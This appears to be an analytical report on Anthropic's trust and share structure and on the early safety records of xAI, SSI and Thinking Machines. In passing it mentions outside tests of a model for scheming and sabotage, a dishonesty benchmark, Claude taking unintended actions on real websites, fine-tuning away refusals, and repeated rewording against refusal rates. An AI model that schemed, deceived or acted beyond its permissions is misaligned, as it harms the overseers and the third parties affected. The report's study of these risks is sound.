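Later trustees included Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he filled one of two empty seats. Just before he joined, three trustees had the right to choose most of the board of Anthropic, which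 investors had valued at $965 billion in May.

The other empty seat was Cuéllar's. He had left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His background in law and international affairs, which Shah had praised in a statement published by Anthropic when Cuéllar became a trustee, suits the new job. But trustees are supposed to be independent of the management they help to oversee, and a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions. The move matters more because later trustees may now expect that they could get jobs at Anthropic too.

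The trustees' expertise also changed. In 2023 they included Christiano, a leading technical researcher on AI safety, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. Just before the listing, the trustees were specialists in global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Such trustees can recognize a reckless or dishonest executive, but they may have to rely on Anthropic for the technical facts about a dangerous model. However, both members of the board's safety and risk committee in October, Narasimhan and Liddell, were directors the trust had elected.

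### Control after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offering closed the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The public bought most of the 1.127 billion shares on offer but got very little control. Anthropic now has five classes of stock, which separate ownership from voting.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
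| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders, through one share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, through one share | Elects four of seven directors | No |

The seven people whom Preqin lists as founders jointly own the company that holds the Class F share. Ben Mann is not one of them, but Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. Class F keeps 50.1 percent of the general vote however many shares Anthropic issues, and that vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If most of these founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class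 A votes.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described this as the first extra voting power for Anthropic's leaders. Founders of technology companies often keep control this way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cited data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders had an additional reason, because each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, which under ordinary rules would also give away most of their votes.

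The listing took power mainly from investors. Before it, the holders of preferred stock elected one director, Razavi. Now the founders' share controls that seat and the two held by the Amodeis, so the founders and the trust choose the whole board. Amazon and Google also look like much less of a concern than they did in 2024. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, put their stakes at 14.6 and 13.4 percent, but both companies hold Class N stock and can't vote those shares in a general vote. Zinner noted that they still have influence as suppliers of computing power, but he had no evidence that any supplier had used it to pressure Anthropic.

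The trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors, but its control over one of them, the "designated" director, is limited. Ifeng explained that if the trust wants to appoint this director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic founder, sits on this committee. Stock-market rules would normally require the committee to be made up of independent directors, but companies controlled by a single shareholder are exempt, which allows her to serve. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust elects most of its board.

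This rule matters because a majority of the seven seats takes four, and the trust can fill only three on its own. For the fourth it may need the support of employees, many of whom own Anthropic stock and so have a financial interest that trustees are meant not to have. They might still side with the trust, since many joined because of the company's mission. Either way, the rule gives them a formal role in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's employees settled informally by threatening to leave.

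### Who can overrule or dissolve the trust

The old thresholds applied to classes of preferred stock that the new charter no longer has. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement Anthropic filed in October as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The founders vote through their Class F share and the employees through Class E, which exists only for votes on a few special matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls these "specified protections." The founders can't overrule the trust alone if they need the employees' votes, and public stockholders can't because the founders' share outvotes all of theirs combined.

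In 2023 the founders and the main investors could override the trust, and employees had no separate say. Now the founders and the employees can override it. This is an improvement if the danger is that investors will put profit before safety, which was Stein-Perlman's main worry, but it does not help if the founders make a bad decision and their staff support it. The founders have been able to block an attack on the trust at every stage, so it is well protected as long as they want to keep it, but its independence from them is much less certain.

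Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, raised a similar doubt. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who become trustees. The founders helped pick the first trustees, and each later group has picked its successors. Frazier thought this could preserve the company's mission but also cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Stokel-Walker added that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties.

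Besides overruling the trust, stockholders might be able to dissolve it. The Class T share has no expiry date, but loops presumed that the trust agreement lets some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust. Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Class T stock disappears or passes to someone not committed to the company's mission. In that case, according to the Reuters report, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. They would no longer answer to any trustees for how they did so.

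The founders can lose their power more easily. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the group for 90 days. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Ordinary stockholders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

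### The trust's power in September 2023 and now

In September 2023, the trustees had no directors on Anthropic's board. If the chief executive had wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, they could have elected one director, who would have lost the vote four to one if nobody else agreed. They could also have asked for information, argued privately or resigned in protest. If the trustees had annoyed the founders and investors enough, those two groups could have taken away the trustees' powers, and the board at the time could have approved it.

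In late April 2026, the trust's four directors could have stopped the release by four votes to three. Six months later, with Kreps's seat still empty, the vote could have been three to three, and Amodei could have broken the tie for his own plan. To prevent that, the trustees would have had to fill the seat first. They have the right to do so after the listing, but if it is the designated seat, the committee can send their choice to the employees.

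Even if the trustees had chosen a majority of the board, those directors would make their own decisions. The trustees can only choose and remove them. Anthropic stated in its registration statement that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It is also unclear whether a decision to release a dangerous model has to go to the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring it. The trust's vote on certain Risk Reports only partly makes up for the lack of such a rule.

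In September 2023 the trust had almost no power of its own, but it had a credible schedule for gaining some. Anthropic kept to that schedule and moved faster than the deadline required. Few of the company's early voluntary promises turned out so well. The trust now has real power over who runs the company, and its decisions influence investors and staff even when nobody could enforce them. But it works slowly, depends on at least some goodwill from the founders or employees, and is not known to have stopped anything the founders wanted to do.

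A comparison of labs at the same age should use the earlier date. At 32 months, Anthropic had a published design for the trust and five trustees, but the trustees had not yet elected a director. A later lab with a similar plan on paper at that age has matched this part of Anthropic's early record, and one with at least one director chosen by outsiders has gone further.

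## What later labs had produced at the same age

At 32 months, Anthropic had published at least thirteen research papers, held back a product, written a scaling policy and designed a trust that had not yet elected a director. Three other senior figures from OpenAI later started labs and talked about safety at the time. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, set up xAI in March 2023. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025.

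### The founding claims

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) makes the plainest claim. On its website, it describes its only goal and product as a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It plans to develop capabilities as quickly as it can "while making sure our safety always remains ahead." Taken literally, this is as strict as Anthropic's pause commitment, because SSI would have to pause work on capabilities whenever safety fell behind. But SSI has not published a way to measure either, so outsiders could not tell if capabilities had overtaken safety.

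In April 2023 Musk offered a theory of safety rather than a promise. He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because people are an interesting part of it. He thought building one might be "the best path to safety," and he repeated the argument when he announced xAI that July. The argument assumes that curiosity leads to care, which is doubtful, since scientists find mice interesting and still dissect them. Musk had also signed an open letter, released in March 2023 about two weeks after he incorporated xAI, that asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

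Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, made the most modest claim about safety. At its launch it promised to contribute to AI safety, partly by "maintaining a high safety bar" for its models, but its main purpose was to let people adapt AI to their own needs. *Inkling* (2026), the announcement of its first model, gives the company's mission as building AI "that extends human will and judgment." SSI is clearly a safety-justified lab, and xAI is arguably one. Thinking Machines doesn't quite fit the definition, but its founders said enough about safety to make the comparison worthwhile.

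### Ages, money and first products

Musk incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023 and announced it on 12 July, so its age differs by about four months depending on which date is used, as Anthropic's does. SSI's founders seem to have set up and announced their company in the same month. Murati announced Thinking Machines on 18 February 2025. She had left OpenAI the previous September, so the company was probably no more than five months old when she announced it.

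Where the table gives two numbers, the first is months from incorporation and the second is months from announcement. A single number for SSI is the same from either date, and a single number for Thinking Machines is months from its announcement.

| | Anthropic | xAI | SSI | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age on 5 December 2026 | 70 / 66 | 45 / 41 | about 30 | 22 |
| First product | 26 / 22 | 8 / 4 | None yet | 7 |
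| Money raised | $1.15 billion by 28 / 24 | About $12 billion by 21 / 17 | Over $7 billion by 25 | $2 billion by 5 |
| Safety research | First papers at 10–11 / 6–7 | No comparable papers | None published | Safety tests of its own models at 17 |
| Restraint in release | Claude held back at about 19 / 15 | None known | Nothing released | One model's weights held back for about a week at 21 |
| Safety framework | 32 / 28 | Draft at 23 / 19, final at 29 / 25 | None; late from announcement, not yet due from incorporation | Too young to judge; release procedure at 17 |
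| Governance check | Trust made public at 32 / 28 | Gave up benefit corporation status by 14 / 10 | None; late from announcement, not yet due from incorporation | Too young to judge |

All three labs raised money much faster than Anthropic did. xAI announced $6 billion rounds in both May and December 2024. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025, before it had a product. SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026).

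In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia also bought a stake in SSI. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) put the total SSI had raised at more than $7 billion, about six times what Anthropic had raised by May 2023. In summer 2026 SSI had just over 50 employees (Globes, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026), about as many as Anthropic had when Dario Amodei held back Claude's release.

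xAI and Thinking Machines also reached the market in less than a third of the time Anthropic took. xAI released its chatbot, Grok, to a limited group of users in November 2023. Thinking Machines began with Tinker, a cloud service that lets developers adapt existing large models without running the computers themselves. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes Tinker as the company's first product. Its first model of its own, Inkling, followed in July 2026, when the company was 17 months old.

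### Safety research

Anthropic published its first papers less than a year after it was founded, so all three labs are old enough to compare with it on research, but none has a similar record.

xAI at least named relevant subjects. When it introduced Grok, it listed research interests that included scalable oversight and making models robust against deliberate attacks, and it said it would work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. It has not followed this with a body of published work like Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades for nine AI companies, reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which was then more than three years old.

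机器之心 reported in August 2026 that it had found no public research from SSI's first two years, and that the company's website had little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Anthropic had published twelve of the thirteen papers by the same age. SSI may have done excellent safety research in private. Nvidia seems to have thought well of its work, since it invested after getting what SiliconANGLE called rare access to the company's secret research. But investors look for work that will make money, so Nvidia's approval isn't evidence about safety. Other labs also can't use SSI's private research to make their models safer.

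Thinking Machines publishes a good deal, mostly about how to train and run models. In its first research article, from September 2025, the company explained why a language model can give different answers to the same question even when its settings rule out random choices, and showed how to prevent this. The answers differ because a busy server processes requests in groups of varying size, which changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. This work is useful to safety researchers, who need to know whether a model's behavior changed because of training or noise, but equally useful to anyone who builds products.

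The company's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's safety papers is Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It describes three kinds of tests on Inkling and a smaller version:

- The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio in 17 languages.
- Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested for weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.
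- The company fine-tuned the models, meaning it trained them further, to see how dangerous someone could make them on purpose.

The last test matters most for a model like Inkling, because its weights are open and anyone can download it and train away its refusals. The company also wants to find out whether it can remove dangerous specialist knowledge, for example by filtering the training data, without making a model generally less capable. Either result would be a contribution, since it would help determine whether powerful open models can ever be safe.

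### Restraint in release

xAI has no known case of holding a model back for safety. It described the first Grok as a very early product with two months of training behind it. In March 2024, a year after its incorporation, it made that model's weights public. The model was probably too weak for this to be dangerous. Grok 4 was close to the frontier when xAI released it in July 2025, and xAI did not publish a report on its safety until six weeks later.

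SSI's case is harder to judge. It announced at its founding that it would sell nothing until it had a safe superintelligence, and at about 30 months it has kept to that. In one respect this is a better signal than Anthropic's delay in 2022, because SSI would lose face by changing course, whereas the public didn't hear about Anthropic's delay until it was ending. But Anthropic had a finished model that people would have wanted, while nobody outside SSI and its investors knows whether SSI has ever had anything to withhold. SSI can also go without revenue more easily than most companies, because investors have funded it in advance.

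In August 2026 SSI seemed close to releasing its first model. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said on a podcast early that month that the company planned to release it before September. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just been given access to a new model that would be the year's most important release. He didn't name the model, and readers guessed it was SSI's. Globes expected the release within days.

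It does not appear to have happened. By early December 2026, more than three months later, SSI had no publicly known model, paper or safety policy. A release could have been consistent with Sutskever's current views. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually, so that the world could see what was coming.

According to rumors reported by Globes, SSI's model keeps learning after release, and its weights change as it reads. Most current models have fixed weights, so a company can test a model once and expect the results to hold fairly well. If the weights keep changing, a test from March may be of little use by June. Some experts quoted in the article thought SSI's approach should be safer, because earlier attempts at continuous learning had sometimes damaged models' safety training and SSI seemed to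 have solved this problem. Nobody outside SSI can yet check whether it has.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (5 November 2026) announced a model whose weights would stay private until outside safety testing was complete. The company expected to publish them the following week. Customers could already use and adapt the model through Tinker. This order makes sense, since the company can cut off a customer who misuses Tinker but can't take back weights it has published. The planned wait was far shorter than Claude's six and a half months, and the company evidently didn't expect bad news, since it gave an expected date before it had the results. Still, it said publicly what it was waiting for, which Anthropic did not do in 2022.

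### xAI's framework and Anthropic's

A safety framework is the only item that a later lab produced at a younger age than Anthropic did. xAI published a draft of its *Risk Management Framework* on 10 February 2025, 23 months after its incorporation, and the final version on 20 August, at 29 months. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) 32 months after its own incorporation. Counting from each company's announcement gives 19 and 25 months for xAI and 28 for Anthropic. By either count, xAI was nine months ahead with its draft and three months ahead with its final version.

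The timing of xAI's draft policy had more to do with a deadline than with foresight. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, when no other lab had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recounts that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. xAI was one of them, and the deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on the day xAI published its draft.

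In the draft, xAI named two dangers, malicious use and loss of control over AI. But it applied the draft only to future models "not currently in development," which excluded Grok and anything xAI was then building. xAI promised a revised version within three months but took more than six, and released Grok 4 in the meantime. By contrast, Anthropic's first policy classified the model it was then selling and set rules for the next one.

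The final text does cover Grok, and it sets numerical limits for deployment. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions on an internal test. For loss of control, it requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

xAI's thresholds measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, whereas Anthropic's first RSP looked at what a model was able to do and required stronger safeguards as its abilities grew. Two models could both answer 4 percent of forbidden questions and meet xAI's condition, even if one gave facts from a school textbook and the other gave working instructions for a weapon. Anthropic's policy would have required much stronger safeguards for the second model.

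An average refusal rate also hides what a patient person can do. Suppose a model answers just under 1 in 20 forbidden questions, someone keeps rewording the same question, and each attempt has the same chance regardless of the others. The chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51,

or slightly better than even. In reality the attempts would not be independent, because a model that refuses one wording will usually refuse similar ones. But people who look for weaknesses in a model do not choose their wordings at random either.

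The companies were closer on security. xAI aimed to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its models, which is roughly what Anthropic required at ASL-3. They differed most on commitments to stop. xAI listed a temporary shutdown among the steps it might take in an emergency, but it never promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic made that promise in 2023 but withdrew it in 2026.

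xAI's defenders have one good point. An outsider can at least understand a numerical threshold, and Anthropic has removed many of its own numbers since 2023. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones that are tied to risk. xAI's numbers meet the first half of that recommendation but hardly the second. The institute also found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment, and no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. Publishing the final text did not stop Grok from producing sexualized images of real people, some of them apparently children, around the start of 2026.

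Even the best frameworks fall well short of the standards of older industries. Papadatos (2025) assessed twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, the median was 18 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, came last with 8 percent. Checking only whether a lab has a framework therefore hides large differences in quality and exaggerates how much a weak framework improves on none.

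Neither SSI nor Thinking Machines was among the twelve companies with published policies that METR listed in December 2025. Counting from its announcement, SSI reached Anthropic's 28 months in October 2026 and is nearly two months late, but counting from incorporation gives it until February 2027. Counting from announcement seems slightly more reasonable for SSI, because outsiders knew about the company from its first month, while Anthropic spent its first four months out of public view. Still, two months either way matters little for a company with no product.

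SSI's plans for the coming year are a better reason for it to adopt a policy soon. In July 2026 it announced that Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. It said it was expanding because its research had become "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Anthropic's first policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. If SSI put the whole tenfold increase into one model, that rule would require a test before training was half finished. A lab that plans to release nothing still needs such a rule, since a model can be stolen or misbehave inside the company.

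Thinking Machines is too young to be late by either count. At 17 months it had published a procedure for deciding when to release weights, based on whether the model is safe and whether the rest of the world is ready for it. The company then chooses the most open form of release that the evidence supports, and widens access as defenses improve. This is less than a safety framework, because it guides the release of a finished model but does not set out which abilities would require which safeguards in a future one.

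The procedure also relies on a comparison with existing open models. Thinking Machines Lab mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond theirs, and concluded that this was unlikely. Anthropic rejected this kind of comparison in 2023, when it refused to count other companies' dangerous models in its baseline. Small increases in risk can accumulate. If each new model were 5 percent more dangerous than the last and every lab considered that immaterial, the danger would more than double after 15 releases. Thinking Machines Lab partly anticipated this objection. It wrote that matching existing models was not sufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling's features made harmful abilities easier to use.

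### Governance checks

Anthropic added a trust to its legal structure, whereas xAI is the only one of these labs known to have abandoned a legal commitment to the public that it started with. Musk set xAI up as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a form similar to Anthropic's, but the company had given up that status by May 2024, when it was 14 months old. This made little practical difference, because the public could not have held the directors to their public duty anyway. xAI is now older than Anthropic was when the trust's first director joined, and it has no known body of outsiders that elects its directors.

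SSI has published no such arrangement either. It relies on its business model, which it describes as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures." The company has resisted some of that pressure, reportedly including an offer from Meta to buy it. Gross, its first chief executive, left for Meta soon afterward, and Sutskever took over. However, Globes reported estimates that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product by August 2026. The insulation lasts only as long as investors stay patient, which they have no duty to do. Again, SSI is late if its age is counted from its announcement, but has until February 2027 if it is counted from incorporation.

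Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic was from the start, and it is too young to expect more. The early signs are mixed. According to press reports in 2025, its founder, Mira Murati, had enough board votes to outweigh all the other directors combined. Yet *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026, in her first public appearance in 18 months, she argued that AI has too few structural checks. She knows the problem well from OpenAI, where she was briefly interim chief executive after the board dismissed Sam Altman. If she builds a check into her own company by the middle of 2027, she will have done so at about the age Anthropic did.

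### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public sources, and used a survey to fill gaps. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and could weight the indicators within each area as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas, using the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

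| Area | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | F (0.65) |

Anthropic had the highest overall grade of the nine companies. xAI fell from fourth place in the previous edition to seventh, and for the first time it did not return the survey. Its grade for frameworks is further evidence that publishing one shows little. xAI received a D, only one step above the D- that the experts gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that had not published a framework. The institute attributed those two D- grades largely to China's regulations.

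The institute told Anthropic to restore the pause commitment it had removed, and no company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The index is imperfect evidence here because it compares companies on the same date instead of at the same age. In June 2026, counting from incorporation, Anthropic was 64 months old and xAI was 39. The extra two years gave Anthropic time to build up the reports and procedures that earn good grades. The experts also rely mostly on public evidence, so they can't easily distinguish a careless company from a secretive one. The institute also has ties to both companies. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first funding round, and Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. But the outside panel limits the influence of these ties, and the gap between a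 C+ and an F is too large for the ties to explain easily.

SSI and Thinking Machines are not in the index because the institute mainly selects companies that have released some of the most capable models. It used a public ranking from 11 April 2026, and neither lab had released a model of its own by then, so their absence is not a judgment on their safety. The institute's experts would also have had almost no material for grading SSI by the same method.

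### Labs founded in 2025 and 2026

Few of the better-known AI labs founded since the start of 2025 gave safety as their main reason for existing, and those that did are mostly nonprofits that do not build frontier models. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, has a similar aim. Its founders, some of whom come from cryptography, want to define safety precisely and then invent mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyze before use. Among companies, AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, lists safety and controllability among the qualities it wants in its systems. Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out to automate scientific discovery and made no comparable claim. The two nonprofits can only be compared with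 Anthropic on research, since they have no frontier models to hold back. Anthropic said it existed because serious safety research needs an institution that works with the largest models, and the nonprofits' founders are betting that it does not.

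## Whether the comparison is fair to later labs

Defenders of xAI, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) or Thinking Machines can argue that the comparison with Anthropic is unfair even if every date in it is correct. The three companies started later, with more money and partly different aims, and they could copy documents that Anthropic had to develop itself. Lawmakers have since made some of those documents compulsory for large companies.

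### Competition

OpenAI released ChatGPT 22 months after Anthropic's incorporation and 18 months after its announcement. Anthropic therefore spent most of its first two years in a field with few customers and little public attention. Musk incorporated xAI about three months after ChatGPT's release, and the other two labs are younger than xAI.

Later labs have a good excuse for not repeating Anthropic's delay of Claude. As Amodei has said, the situation in 2022 was a one-time overhang. Customers who can't get a good model from one lab now use another.

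Competition explains much less about the rest of the early record. Anthropic published its scaling policy and its account of the trust almost ten months after ChatGPT appeared, when it was already selling Claude. It also kept publishing research. Nine of the thirteen early papers came out in the year before ChatGPT, and the other four in the three months after it. Researchers had presumably begun most of the work on those four before ChatGPT appeared, so the papers show only that competition did not stop Anthropic from sharing finished work.

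Critics say Anthropic entered a crowded market and made it more crowded, but the founders of later labs chose to do the same. Anyone who accepts competition as an excuse for xAI should accept it, at least in part, for Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped similar pledges, and that some of the companies made their commitments depend on what competitors did. If the excuse is good enough for all of them, outsiders can learn very little from a promise to pause about how a lab will behave in a close race.

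### Money

Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion five months after its announcement, about 16 times the $124 million that Anthropic announced when it was four months old. SSI has raised more than $7 billion in total, or roughly $140 million for each of its 50 or so employees. Anthropic had about as many employees in the summer of 2022 and had raised about $14 million for each.

A defender can reply that frontier models cost far more now, so the later labs were perhaps no richer than Anthropic relative to the cost of competing. If the cost of training a frontier model only doubled every year between May 2021 and July 2025, it rose about 16-fold, and Thinking Machines' $2 billion covered no larger a share of it than Anthropic's $124 million had. The increase may well have been larger, given the tenfold yearly growth in computing power that Anthropic described in 2023.

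Most of what Anthropic did for safety in its first years was cheap. Its early experiments used fairly small models, and experiments of that size become cheaper as chips improve. A few people can write a safety framework in some months. Setting up a trust mainly costs legal fees, though the founders may later lose some control. The cost of frontier models is therefore a weak reason for a later lab to publish no safety research.

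A lab with years of funding also has less excuse to blame competition, because it can afford to wait for its safety tests. SSI's investors have already funded it for more than two years without a product.

### Purpose

It seems fair to hold founders to what they said. SSI promised much more than Thinking Machines, so it faces the strictest test and Thinking Machines faces a milder one.

Thinking Machines Lab has since added to what people can expect of it. It described its July 2026 release procedure as a high-level framework, not a complete release standard, and promised a fuller version covering evaluations, who gets access, and the conditions for stopping. Murati also complained, as Dina reported, about the lack of structural checks on AI, which adds to those expectations.

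Judging labs only by their own claims rewards founders for saying nothing about safety, since a company that never mentions it can't break a promise about it. The danger from a model also doesn't depend on its maker's mission. Someone who downloads Inkling and trains away its refusals gets the same abilities whatever Thinking Machines promised about safety.

A lab's claims are the right standard for its honesty, and its models' abilities are the right standard for its precautions. SSI could fail to live up to its claims even if its model were harmless, and a lab that promised nothing could still take too few precautions for what its models can do. The legal definitions follow the standard based on abilities, and California decides which companies to regulate by their computing power and revenue, regardless of why they were founded.

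### Secrecy

Safe Superintelligence's best defense is that it has no users to protect and that publishing could help less careful rivals. The second argument is stronger than it looks because the company treats safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve "in tandem," and a paper about its safety methods might also show others how to build a more capable model. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023 for generally not publishing its capabilities research.

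This is a reason to keep methods private, but a lab can publish a safety framework without revealing them. A rival could not have used Anthropic's first framework to build a better model.

The claim about users is weaker, because a model can do harm before its release. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

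Developers can disclose risks without telling everyone. California's Senate Bill 53 normally requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies). The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers can also remove trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

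SSI probably has no duty to send such summaries, since it has no known sales, but it could voluntarily do something similar. It may already share information privately with a government or an outside examiner. If so, it has not told the public, though saying so would do it no harm.

### Imitation

Anthropic wanted other labs to copy its scaling policy. In a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, it wrote that it was adopting its own "unilaterally" and would like all frontier developers to have one. It called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

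Copying has made safety frameworks much easier to produce, and a founder could have a presentable one in a week or two. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to the policies of twelve companies and to example drafts that METR wrote itself, including one for labs whose models are still behind the frontier. METR calls the drafts illustrative and doesn't recommend them, but it offers to advise labs directly.

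Because safety frameworks are now easy to copy, one published today is weaker evidence of a company's concern for safety than the same text would have been in September 2023. It can still protect people just as well if the company follows it. Labs with no framework also have less excuse, particularly Thinking Machines, since one of METR's drafts is meant for labs at roughly its stage.

The parts that labs leave out when they copy are more revealing. In December 2025, METR compared the twelve companies' safety policies on nine common elements. All twelve policies included safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Six companies, including Anthropic, had all nine elements. xAI had six, lacking conditions for halting development, a plan to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, and a schedule for testing.

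Those three elements could all slow a company down or produce unwelcome results. But METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague paragraph could count as much as a detailed rule. It also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company dropped the pause commitment.

### From a voluntary act to a legal duty

Publishing a framework was entirely voluntary in September 2023. It became an expectation in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Anthropic and xAI, committed to it in Seoul. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

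xAI thus accepted a version of the pause commitment in Seoul but left it out of its own framework. Anthropic accepted it as well, and version 3 of its scaling policy, which has no general promise to stop, fits it poorly. The commitments do let companies change their approach if they explain why in public, which Anthropic did.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the commitments. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty, but by METR's lists only twelve had published a framework by December 2025. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents, and the remaining six, including Mistral AI, had published neither. SSI and Thinking Machines were not among the twenty.

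California went further with Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The legislature noted in the law that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law has two levels of duties:

- A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
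- A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. It must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The revenue test keeps most young labs out of the stricter group. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers raised the limit and dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic would have been exempt from the framework requirement in September 2023 under either limit, because Notice.co estimates its 2022 revenue at about $10 million. A lab in the same position today has no more legal duty in California to write a framework than Anthropic had, so it still deserves credit for writing one.

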